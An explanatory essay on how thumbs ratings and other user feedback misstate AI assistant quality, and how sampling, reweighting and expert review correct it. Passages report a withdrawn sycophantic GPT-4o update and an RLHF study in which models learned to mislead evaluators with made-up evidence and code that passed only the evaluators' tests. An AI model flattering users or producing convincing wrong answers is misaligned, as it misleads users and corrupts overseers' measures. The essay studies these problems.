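# User feedback as a measure of AI assistant quality, and how sampling and expert review correct it

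## What user feedback records and what it leaves out

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use a large language model to answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. The companies that run them want to know how good the replies are, and the quickest way to find out is from the people who receive them. Under a reply there is usually a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button, often with a box for a comment. The company's logs also record what people did next, such as rephrasing the question, copying the text, closing the window or coming back the next morning. The company turns this data into monthly figures on a dashboard. The most familiar is the positivity rate, which is thumbs-up as a share of all thumbs. It covers only the replies that people chose to rate, so a rate of 90% doesn't mean that nine in ten answers were good.

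That reading can be far off, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an assistant gives one million answers a month, one per conversation, and 200,000 of them are failures, meaning that a qualified reviewer with time to check would judge them wrong, unsafe or inadequate. The true success rate is then 80%. In practice, nobody at the company knows how many answers are failures. The company has to estimate this ground truth, the standard for checking every other measure, from what it can observe.

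### Four meanings of quality

A tenant asks an AI assistant how much notice she must give before moving out. It replies warmly and clearly that one month is enough, but the law where she lives requires three.

That answer can be judged on at least four criteria: whether it pleased the user, whether it was correct, whether the task succeeded, and whether she was better off later. She was pleased because it was the reply she had hoped for, but it was incorrect. She also failed to end the lease on the day she wanted, though a correct answer would not have guaranteed success, because she could still have posted the letter to the wrong address. Whether she was better off later depends on whether she ends up paying two months' rent on an empty flat.

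OpenAI separates these questions in its own documents. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company considers when deciding which answers to reward in training, with "are the answers correct" and "do users like them" as separate items. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) puts leaving with the job done ahead of clicks and time spent, and distinguishes long-term usefulness from liking an answer in the moment. *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) advises businesses to measure task success by defining what "done" means and checking it in the system where the work happens, for example when a support ticket closes or a code change passes its tests. The scorecard is partly a sales pitch, but its definition of task success is sensible.

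The four need separating because they do not always move together. In *MemUse* (2026), a small study, forty people talked with assistants that had different amounts of memory of earlier conversations. Accuracy on direct questions about those conversations rose from 44.9% for an assistant that kept only a summary to 78.8% in the best set-up, but satisfaction stayed flat, with a correlation of 0.008. The users may not have had much chance to notice the difference, because the remembered facts seldom appeared in ordinary replies, and about as seldom with a large memory as with a small one. The result therefore does not show that people don't care about accuracy.

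*PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf, shows a similar gap between user satisfaction and task success. The raters are simulated users, so the figures show how the gap arises but are weak evidence of its size among people. On tasks where the agent had failed to carry out the action, satisfaction averaged 3.55 out of 5 at delivery and 2.39 once the simulated user had learned the actual result. In some of these cases, the agent had rightly stopped because the user had asked only for a draft or wanted to review first. At delivery, 62% of those users judged the task done, but only 7% did after seeing that the website had not changed. Checking the outcome therefore helps only if it is compared with what the user wanted.

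The largest body of evidence concerns the difference between pleasing users and benefiting them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. They looked for "disempowerment potential", their term for signs that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. Positivity rates were above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential, and for those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. The rate was well below average where users had acted on the assistant's words, for instance by sending a message it had drafted, and these transcripts often contain regret ("it wasn't me").

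Users seem to have given a thumbs down when they had recognised harm and a thumbs up otherwise. This is only an interpretation, because they rated whole conversations and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply.

### What each signal can record

Explicit feedback is a rating or comment that the user gives on purpose, and implicit feedback is what the user's behaviour suggests about an answer. Researchers draw this line in different places. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) counts a rephrased question as an explicit cue, while *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) treats even "Great job!" as implicit when it occurs inside the chat. Purpose is the more useful test. By that test, "that's wrong" is explicit because the user means to comment on the answer, while a rephrased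 question is implicit because the user just wants a better answer.

| Signal | User pleased | Answer correct | Task succeeded | Better off later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb | Yes, for those who click | Only if the user can tell | Only if the result is already visible | Rarely, as the click tends to come first |
| Comment | Yes, often with a reason | Sometimes, and it may locate the error | If the user mentions it | If the user comes back to report it |
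| Rephrased question | Hints at displeasure | No | Hints that it has not yet | No |
| A/B test | Which version pleases more | Only if someone checks the answers | Only if the company tracks outcomes | Only with long follow-up |
| Return visit | Weakly | No | Weakly | No |

Comments and rephrasings give more detail than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they are a poor basis for a score. In 2024 Don-Yehiya and colleagues manually reviewed 223 conversations from a public collection and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. The user repeated or rephrased the request in 37 cases, asked for clarification in 24, pointed out an error and corrected it in 18, and pointed out an error without correcting it in 13. Only 9 were praise, which would be an implausibly low approval rate of 9%. The researchers explain that correcting a model helps users get what they came for, while thanking it has little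 practical use. The balance between praise and complaint therefore depends on what people gain by giving feedback as well as on how good the answers were.

Praise doesn't reliably mark a good answer either. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In some of the examples they read, users were praising the model for going along with requests it should have declined. Part of their data came from a site where people go to test models, so such behaviour is probably more common there than among ordinary customers.

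Rephrasing has the opposite ambiguity. A user who asks for axis labels after seeing a chart may be pointing out an omission, or may have only just thought of the labels. Software that scans logs for feedback has the same problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' automatic method flagged 134 passages in their hand-checked set, and 58 of them matched the human annotation. They reasonably considered many of the mismatches debatable, but a company that counts such flags includes those debatable cases in its total.

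An A/B test shows two versions of the assistant to randomly split groups of users and compares the groups. Because the split is random, a difference between the groups comes from the versions or from chance, not from who happened to use which. The random split doesn't change what the company measures, however. OpenAI describes comparing versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a test of that kind finds the version people like and use more. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users in one such test preferred an update to the GPT-4o model and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days as too flattering.

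Return visits are even harder to interpret. OpenAI treats daily, weekly or monthly returns as evidence that the product is useful, which is reasonable on average. But it also says in the same document that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The tenant might come back tomorrow because she trusts the assistant, or because her landlord has rejected the letter. If the answer had been right, she might not have needed to come back.

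### From an answer to a click

The path from the tenant's question to a number on a dashboard has four steps.

1. The answer is right or wrong. This is settled before anyone reacts to it.
2. The user perceives it as right or wrong. The tenant has the text and whatever she already knows, which on this subject is not much, since that is why she asked.
3. The user decides whether to click. She may be grateful, annoyed, in a hurry, or unaware that the button exists.
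4. The click enters a dashboard or a training signal.

Information about whether an answer was correct is lost at the second step, when the user judges the answer, and again at the third, when the user may or may not rate it. At the second step, feedback cannot distinguish a wrong answer that looks right from one that is right, and a correct answer that the user did not want to hear can look wrong. At the third, most judgments go unrecorded because few users rate answers, and those who do are not a random sample.

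Even if every user gave feedback, errors in judging correctness would distort it. Suppose, unrealistically, that users rate all of the million illustrative answers and base each rating on whether the answer seems correct. If they notice half of the 200,000 failures and never reject a correct answer, they give 100,000 thumbs-down, and the positivity rate is 90%, ten points too high. If they also reject one in eight of the 800,000 correct answers, they give another 100,000 thumbs-down, and the positivity rate falls to 80%, which matches the true success rate only by coincidence. Half of the thumbs-down are on correct answers, and half of the failures have a thumbs-up. An engineer who set out to fix the disliked answers would spend half the time on answers with nothing wrong.

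With the decision to click included, the problem can be written out. Let $N$ be the number of answers and $F$ the number of failures. Let $m$ be the share of failures that users notice and $w$ the share of correct answers that they wrongly reject. Let $c_D$ be the chance that a user who thinks an answer is wrong clicks thumbs-down, and $c_U$ the chance that a user who thinks it is right clicks thumbs-up. The expected counts are then

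$$D = c_D\,[\,Fm + (N-F)\,w\,]$$

$$U = c_U\,[\,F(1-m) + (N-F)(1-w)\,]$$

The company knows $N$, $D$ and $U$, but not $F$, $m$, $w$, $c_D$ or $c_U$. Two equations cannot determine five unknowns. Even ten million answers would only give steadier values of $D$ and $U$, leaving the same five unknowns. The real situation is messier, since people also click because of tone, length or speed. Someone has to check at least some of the answers to find out whether they were right.

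Silence is just as hard to interpret, because a user who notices an error but carries on leaves the same log as one who never saw it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left this case out of their categories because it can be recognised only when somebody has already marked the error. They do cite an older collection, made with a 2019 chatbot, in which errors were marked. A sample of 100 conversations contained 48 marked errors and only 11 pieces of critical feedback. That sample is small and comes from a much weaker system, and it can't show how often users missed an error and how often they noticed one but didn't respond.

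How much the earlier losses matter depends on the fourth step, where the feedback is used. A misleading positivity rate on a dashboard misinforms the people who read it, but they can still overrule it. In training, the model writes answers, the system scores them against a set of reward signals, and an update makes higher-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI has used thumbs ratings from ChatGPT as one such signal. If the ratings favour answers that merely look right, training will make such answers more common, without an analyst in between who could notice the problem.

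### The case for feedback

Feedback is still useful. It costs almost nothing per click and arrives within seconds, whereas an expert review is expensive and may take weeks. It also comes from the one person who knows what was wanted. A lawyer reviewing the tenant's conversation can say that the notice period was wrong, but may not know that the tenant needed a letter she could send that evening. OpenAI, in the same post that describes what went wrong with thumbs ratings, writes that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". The claim is plausible, though OpenAI gives no figure for it.

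The best recent evidence comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They asked language models to improve faulty answers, sometimes with the user's critical remark and sometimes without it. On answers from real conversations, a large model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the remark and 70% without it. A small model did so in 53% and 26% of cases. The test favours revisions made with the remark, because it counted a revision as successful if it addressed that remark. The automatic scoring also agreed only weakly with a human check on the real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

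Their other experiment is cleaner because the errors were known. They had a model plant a specific error in each of a set of good answers, and the scoring agreed well with the human check (0.81). The large model repaired 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it, while the small model repaired 77.9% and 42.7%. But the model that planted the errors also wrote the feedback, so the feedback was always right. The experiment therefore shows how much correct feedback helps, but not how often users' complaints are correct.

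Even a justified complaint may not mean the answer was bad in general. In the real conversations, an automatic filter judged that only 47.9% of the remarks would apply to everyone asking the same question. Much of the rest reflected the user's taste or circumstances, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. The assistant needs that remark to help this user, but it is very weak evidence that the first recipe was a failure.

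The evidence supports using feedback to find and repair particular faults, but gives little support for using it to estimate how many faults there are. To correct that estimate, a company first has to understand which users leave feedback, and why they approve wrong answers and reject right ones. It then has to decide which conversations it may read, find the risky and uncertain ones, draw and weight a sample, and have experts review it. Only then can it combine the experts' judgements with the signals that are easier to collect and decide what to release.

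## Which users leave feedback, and how that distorts the average

### How many answers users rate

Users leave most answers unrated. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied the logs of a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, 372 randomly chosen developers sent it about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations. They rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%, with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The sample excluded anyone who had made ten requests or fewer, so these were regular users with plenty of chances to find the button. The researchers think the main reason is that developers in the middle of a task gain little by stopping to rate a reply.

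Feedback rates depend on whether one counts users, conversations or answers. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. In the first three and a half months, 31% of users clicked at least one thumb, and 19% of conversations contained one. But a conversation had about 23 messages, and users rated only about 4% of the bot's messages, half up and half down. The paper's tables put thumbs-up at 1.9% to 2.3% over all conversations, and thumbs-down at 2.0% to 2.2%. Its text gives a higher thumbs-up rate, 2.6%, which covers only ordinary conversations. People whose conversations contained many messages flagged as unsafe, often because they were trying to provoke the bot, gave a thumbs-up to only 1.5% of the bot's messages.

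The way a company asks for feedback also matters. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a small trial in which participants had agreed to rate each analysis they completed, and they submitted 96 ratings for 111 conversations (86.5%). This isn't strictly a response rate, because one analysis could take several conversations. Ordinary products ask less directly. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a study with eBay users and stakeholders, found that feedback features often didn't explain what users would gain by responding. It also warns that asking users to "provide helpful feedback" can put them off by implying that only some feedback is welcome. If so, the wording affects which opinions a company receives as well as how many.

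### Rated and unrated answers compared

A low feedback rate would do little harm if the rated answers resembled the rest. A poll of a thousand people can describe a whole country if the pollster picks them at random. To find out whether the rated answers are typical, someone has to judge rated and unrated answers by the same standard. Xu and colleagues used crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, for this. Three crowdworkers judged each sampled message as good or bad, and the majority decided.

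| What the user did | Bot messages | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no feedback | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs-down, other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 2,272 | 45.8% |

The thumbs carry information about quality, since crowdworkers approved of liked messages far more often than disliked ones. But the score they produce is far too low. The counts in the table give a positivity rate of 48%, while weighting the approval rate in each row by its number of messages suggests that crowdworkers would have called about 82% of all messages good.

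Part of this 34-point gap comes from which messages users chose to rate. By the crowdworkers' standard, users rated about 6.8% of the bad messages and 3.3% of the good ones, so bad messages were over-represented and only 68% of the rated messages were good. The rest comes from disagreement, because crowdworkers approved of almost half of the messages that users had disliked. Selection accounts for about 14 points and disagreement for about 20, so even a perfect correction for selection would have left the score far too low.

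Crowdworkers can also misjudge messages. They marked messages bad for being inappropriate, off topic, nonsensical or repetitive, or for ignoring what the user had just said. Factual error was not among their reasons, so a fluent falsehood could pass as good. Users may also have had reasons for disliking a message that an outsider couldn't see. The bot was a 2022 system made for open-ended chat, and the percentages will be different for today's assistants. The study is still worth citing because the same people judged both rated and unrated messages.

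### Why there is no standard correction

The balance of praise and complaints varies a great deal between products, so a company can't correct its positivity rate by adding a fixed number of points. In Sharma and colleagues' Claude data, the monthly positivity rate was between 73% and 76% in the last three months of 2024 and reached 84% by October 2025. Adding BlenderBot's 34 points to 84% would give an impossible success rate of 118%.

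The balance of praise and complaint also depends on how feedback is collected. Besides counting thumbs, Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of the developers' follow-up messages. About 7% of all the developers' messages were negative and about 1% were positive, so only about one in eight of those that expressed a feeling was positive. In a check on 150 messages, the model's label matched that of two human readers 75% of the time. The likely reason for the imbalance is the one Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave, that a complaint can get the answer fixed while praise achieves little. Negative conversations were also longer, at about ten turns compared with four for neutral ones. A long conversation offers more chances to complain, so counting messages gives extra weight to conversations that went badly.

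Outside judges can be harsher than users as well as kinder. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers assistants that guide people through recipes and DIY jobs. Three annotators rescored 100 conversations, 20 for each user rating from 1 to 5. The users' average for this sample was therefore 3.0, while the annotators' was 2.7. Among 5,000 user ratings also studied, most were bunched at 1 and 5. The paper's explanation is that people rate after strong experiences. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if people treated the five-point scale as a choice between like and dislike.

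None of this shows whether Claude's positivity rate is too high or too low, and even its rise may not mean that the answers improved. Suppose that 80% of the answers were good throughout and that users could always tell which ones were. The 75.7% positivity rate in October 2024 would then mean that users were rating failures 1.28 times as often as good answers. If they were rating failures only 0.78 times as often a year later, the positivity rate would rise to the observed 83.7% without any improvement in the answers. Sharma and colleagues warn that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed, for example because fewer people click to report basic failures as models get better at basic tasks. Software development's share of the rated conversations did shrink over the period. Claude may well have improved too, but the positivity rate alone can't show whether it did.

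### Missing not at random

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. In user feedback, the missing values are users' opinions of the answers they didn't rate, and they are missing not at random if users rate bad answers more or less often than good ones.

In the illustrative month of one million answers, 800,000 are good and 200,000 are failures. To isolate the effect of selection, assume that users always recognize a failure. If they rate 1% of the good answers and 5% of the failures, they give 8,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down. The positivity rate is then 8,000 out of 18,000, or 44%, which is 36 points below the true success rate of 80% even though every rating is correct.

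The usual margin of error does not account for this distortion. With 18,000 ratings, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 43.7% to 45.2%, but it covers only chance variation and assumes that the ratings are a random sample.

An analyst can't work out the share of good answers from the clicks alone, because many combinations of answer quality and rating rates produce the same clicks. If only half of the million answers were good, and users rated 1.6% of the good ones and 2% of the failures, they would also give 8,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down. The table shows four of the possible combinations.

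| True success rate | Good answers that users rate | Failures that users rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44.4% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 2% | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 95% | 0.84% | 20% | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Treating the positivity rate as a quality score assumes the first row, where users are equally likely to rate good answers and failures. The click data provide no evidence for that row over the others.

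The algebra shows what is missing. Let $Q$ be the true success rate. Because users always judge correctly in this example, the earlier equations for thumbs-up and thumbs-down shrink to $U = c_U N Q$ and $D = c_D N (1-Q)$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{Q}{1-Q} = \frac{U}{D}\,k, \qquad k = \frac{c_D}{c_U}$$

Users are $k$ times as likely to rate a failure as they are to rate a good answer. In the table, $k$ is 1.25 in the second row and 5 in the third. The positivity rate is too low when $k$ is above 1 and too high when it is below 1. A company that knew $k$ could calculate $Q$, but it can't get $k$ from the clicks because it doesn't know how many of the unrated answers were failures.

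Without any assumption about $k$, the clicks show only that the true success rate is between 0.8% and 99%, because at least 8,000 answers were good and at least 10,000 were failures. The width of that range equals the share of answers without a rating, so it would shrink to 13.5 points if users rated 86.5% of answers, as in the genomics trial. Getting more ratings therefore helps a great deal, but few consumer products could come close to that rate, and users would still have to judge the answers correctly.

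### Reweighting by topic

There is one form of selection bias that a company can correct from its own logs. People rate some subjects more readily than others, and the company can see how many conversations it has on each. It can calculate the positivity rate within each topic and then average the topics according to their share of all answers instead of their share of the ratings:

$$\hat{Q} = \sum_c \pi_c\, p_c$$

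Here $\pi_c$ is topic $c$'s share of all answers and $p_c$ is the positivity rate within that topic. Pollsters use the same method, called post-stratification, to correct a sample with too many pensioners and too few students.

Suppose the illustrative assistant gives 600,000 answers to writing requests, of which 90% are good, and 400,000 to legal and tax questions, of which 65% are good. Overall, 80% are good. Users rate 1% of the writing answers and 5% of the legal and tax answers, regardless of quality. Legal and tax answers therefore receive most of the ratings, and the raw positivity rate is 71%. Weighting each topic by its share of all answers gives 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 65% = 80%, the true rate.

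Reweighting worked because, within each topic, users were equally likely to rate good and bad answers. Suppose instead that they still rate 1% of good writing answers and 5% of good legal and tax answers, but in both topics are five times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one. The positivity rate falls to 64% for writing and 27% for legal and tax questions, and the raw overall rate falls to 33%. Reweighting raises the overall rate to only 49%, which is still 31 points too low, because the rate within each topic is now too low.

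Dividing the topics more finely helps only if the finer topics explain why people click. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), two researchers at Cisco, give the example of password resets in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. Everyone in that group has asked for much the same thing, but users who are still locked out may be much more likely to click than those who got in. The researchers suggest repeating the calculation with finer topics. If the estimate changes, the assumption probably failed for the coarser topics. An unchanged estimate is mildly reassuring but doesn't prove that the assumption holds, since the same bias could be present in every group, however small.

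### Adding knowledge of how users respond

Morandi and Viswanathan try to supply the missing $k$ with a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone looks at the data. In their prior, users rate roughly 7% of good answers and are roughly 2.5 times as likely to rate a failure, with some leeway around both figures. The prior includes no assumption about how good the answers are.

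They tested the method in a simulation, because checking an estimate requires knowing the true value. They took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which the language model GPT-4 had scored each answer from 1 to 10, and counted a score of 7 or more as good. Software sorted the questions into 18 topics by similarity of meaning. They then simulated users who always judged correctly but were more likely to rate failures than good answers, by a factor that varied between topics up to a set maximum. They hid the scores and tried to recover the true success rate, 62.5%, from the simulated ratings.

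| Maximum value of $k$ in any topic | Error of raw positivity rate | Error after topic reweighting | Error with weak prior | Error with informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (failures no likelier to be rated) | 2.5 points | 0.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The informed prior kept the error between 4 and 13 points throughout. At a maximum of ten to one, the paper's main setting, every Bayesian version without that prior missed by 22 to 33 points. The paper's abstract puts the error of the raw positivity rate at 25 to 43 points, but its results show errors as low as 2.5. The abstract's range therefore leaves out a case in which the correction does harm. When users were no more likely to rate failures than successes, the raw rate was nearly right, and the informed model corrected for a bias that didn't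 exist, which moved the estimate 12.5 points away from the truth.

The model's prior also matched the simulated users unusually well. The simulation drew the rating rate for good answers from a range of 2% to 12%, whose average is exactly the 7% in the prior. At the main setting, the median value of $k$ was about 3.2, close to the prior's 2.5. The errors were largest at the two ends of the table, where the simulated users differed most from the prior. Other conditions were generous too. Users rated about 17% of answers at the main setting, against the 0.5% to 5% that the researchers cite for real deployments. The researchers also left out nearly half of the answers because they didn't fit any topic well enough. A company that did the same would be estimating the quality of only about half its conversations.

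In 50 repetitions of the main setting, the model's 95% interval always contained the true value, but it was typically 40 points wide, which is too wide to show whether this month's assistant is better than last month's. Topic reweighting in the same test gave intervals about 6 points wide, but none of the 50 contained the true value. Comparing how well the two models fit the clicks would not have exposed this problem, because they predicted the clicks almost equally well.

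Morandi and Viswanathan say that a real company can get its prior by reading the response rates off its dashboard. But the dashboard shows thumbs as a share of all answers, while the model uses the share of good answers and the share of failures that users rate. To convert one into the other, they suggest assuming that about half of the answers are good. In the illustrative month, that assumption gives rating rates of 1.6% and 2%, so $k$ is 1.25. Putting 1.25 into the formula gives a success rate of 50%, which is the same as the assumed rate, while the true rate is 80%.

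The researchers deny that this is circular. They argue that any plausible level of quality, which they put at 30% to 70%, implies values of $k$ that their wide prior allows. But a prior that wide does little to narrow down which level is correct. They also cite industry surveys in which negative feedback is 1.5 to 6 times as common as positive. If we use those figures as values of $k$, the true success rate in the example could be anywhere from 55% to 83%.

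The paper also cites a real deployment, outside its simulation, in which feedback suggested a quality of 34% when the true figure was 83%. The source is Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, an earlier filing about the same method that shares an author with the paper. The paper describes the 83% as "recovered" and leaves confirmation on a real deployment with independent labels to future work. BlenderBot's 34-point gap suggests that a gap this large is possible, but the 83% should not count as a measured success rate.

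A company needs some judgements that do not depend on users choosing to click in order to find out which row of the table it is in. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the model against a small set of answers that people have judged. If experts review a random sample of all answers, rated and unrated, and find that 80% are good, the company has measured its success rate directly. In the simplified example, it also learns that $k$ is 5, and could use that to interpret the thumbs until the next review. It is uncertain how long that value stays valid. Morandi and Viswanathan expect response habits to carry over from one model to the next as long as the buttons stay the same, whereas Sharma and colleagues suspect that better models change who clicks. It is safer to measure $k$ again after each major release.

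## Why users approve wrong answers

Even a company that had fully corrected for who clicks would still count the tenant's approval of the wrong notice period as a success.

How much approvals of wrong answers mislead a developer depends largely on $m$, the share of failures that users notice. The developer can't measure $m$ from its logs, but researchers can estimate it better by showing people answers already known to be right or wrong. Researchers have also used these experiments to identify some of the things that make errors harder to notice.

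### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answers contained clear errors: one recommended watering the plant every day, one multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and one gave a starting dose five times too high. After viewing the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. The correct answers averaged 3.78 and the wrong ones 3.63.

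The researchers then told all the participants whether the answer had been correct, and the gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew from 0.08 to 1.94 standard deviations. The participants evidently cared whether the answer was right but could hardly tell from the text, which is usually all a user has when asked for a thumbs up or down.

Real users have some advantages over these participants. They ask their own questions, often know something about the subject, and can look things up or ask again. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they checked answers some of the time, though only 14 people said they always did. The experiment also used only three wrong answers, one for each subject, and other errors might be easier or harder to spot.

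In the first experiment of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people each read a language model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions, with the model's explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers scored these estimates by AUC, which is how often a person had more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, and the participants scored 59% to 60%. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers scored 75% to 78%, so they contained information about which answers were shaky that readers didn't get from the wording.

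On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions, so their doubts weren't a good guide to its errors.

The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all long superseded, and the researchers chose questions that these models got wrong 37% to 50% of the time. Today's assistants would get more of them right. Users may not notice a larger share of the remaining errors, though, because developers may have already fixed the ones that were easy to spot.

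### Length and confident wording

A second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the models' answers. Another 179 people saw answers that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. People were more confident in answers that expressed more certainty, which is sensible, but for all three models they also trusted long explanations more than short ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 54%, compared with 57% for answers with no explanation.

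Explanations have a similar effect on what people do. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 308 participants in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. If that holds in ordinary use, a well-explained wrong answer leads to fewer rephrased questions as well as fewer thumbs-down, so a company that checks its ratings against user behaviour will see both improve.

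Warren and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, telling users how confident the system is. They tried labels, percentages, a coloured bubble and a sentence in the answer, along with icons for sources. The effects were small and disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Before then, among participants who saw some sign of confidence, perceived accuracy was 3.62 when the confidence shown was low and 3.77 when it was high. Correct answers raised perceived accuracy by almost exactly the same amount, even though the confidence markers were assigned without regard to correctness. A company could probably gain some approval by adding a reassuring label without improving its answers.

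People also disagree about what such labels mean. One of eight users the same team interviewed thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that".

Wording that reflects a model's confidence can help users recognize wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" on the least confident answers. People distinguished right from wrong answers better among those responses than they had with the models' default explanations. This was a simulation using existing data, and it depends on internal confidence being a reasonable guide to correctness, which it isn't always.

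### Training on approval

Training on ratings could make errors harder to notice, since it can reward answers that merely look right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company trains a second model to predict people's ratings, then trains the assistant to give answers with high predicted ratings.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing without anyone intending it. They compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could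 run the code and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, an incentive ordinary users don't have.

One version of the training reward for the reading task came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two answers and pick the better one, which is similar to giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Another version came from people's judgements of similar arguments. There was no large collection of human judgements for the programming task, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot had typically written two or three simple tests. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the humans agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

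| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

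Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. In the second row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

The researchers read the outputs to find out why. On the reading task, the trained models' outputs contained more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing made-up evidence. One output supported a false claim about open-access journals with made-up national statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model's code was harder to read, so evaluators relied on testing it, and its faulty programs passed their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, yet it passed every test the evaluators had written. Lack of effort doesn't explain these mistakes, because the student evaluators spent slightly longer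 on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The models were small, with about seven billion parameters. Only ten people judged the programs, so the result for that task is barely statistically significant. Companies now train on many signals besides approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the resulting model misled people far less often, so the problem comes from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The experiment by Warren and colleagues shows that people still miss errors, but it didn't compare a model before and after training, so it can't show whether current methods make this worse.

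The illustrative assistant can be used to show how such a change would affect a dashboard. Suppose that a new version fails 220,000 times a month instead of 200,000, and that its errors are harder to see, so users notice 30% of them instead of 50%. This is roughly the drop in the first row of the table, where the share of wrong answers that evaluators declined to approve fell from 53% to 30%. Assume also that users never reject a correct answer, and that they rate 1% of the answers they think are good and 5% of those they think are bad.

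| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 200,000 | 220,000 |
| True success rate | 80% | 78% |
| Failures that users notice | 100,000 | 66,000 |
| Answers that seem good | 900,000 | 934,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 9,000 | 9,340 |
| Thumbs-down | 5,000 | 3,300 |
| Positivity rate | 64% | 74% |

The assistant has got worse, yet its positivity rate has risen by ten points. A smaller drop in the share of failures that users notice could also raise the rate. With 220,000 failures, the rate rises whenever users notice fewer than about 45% of them.

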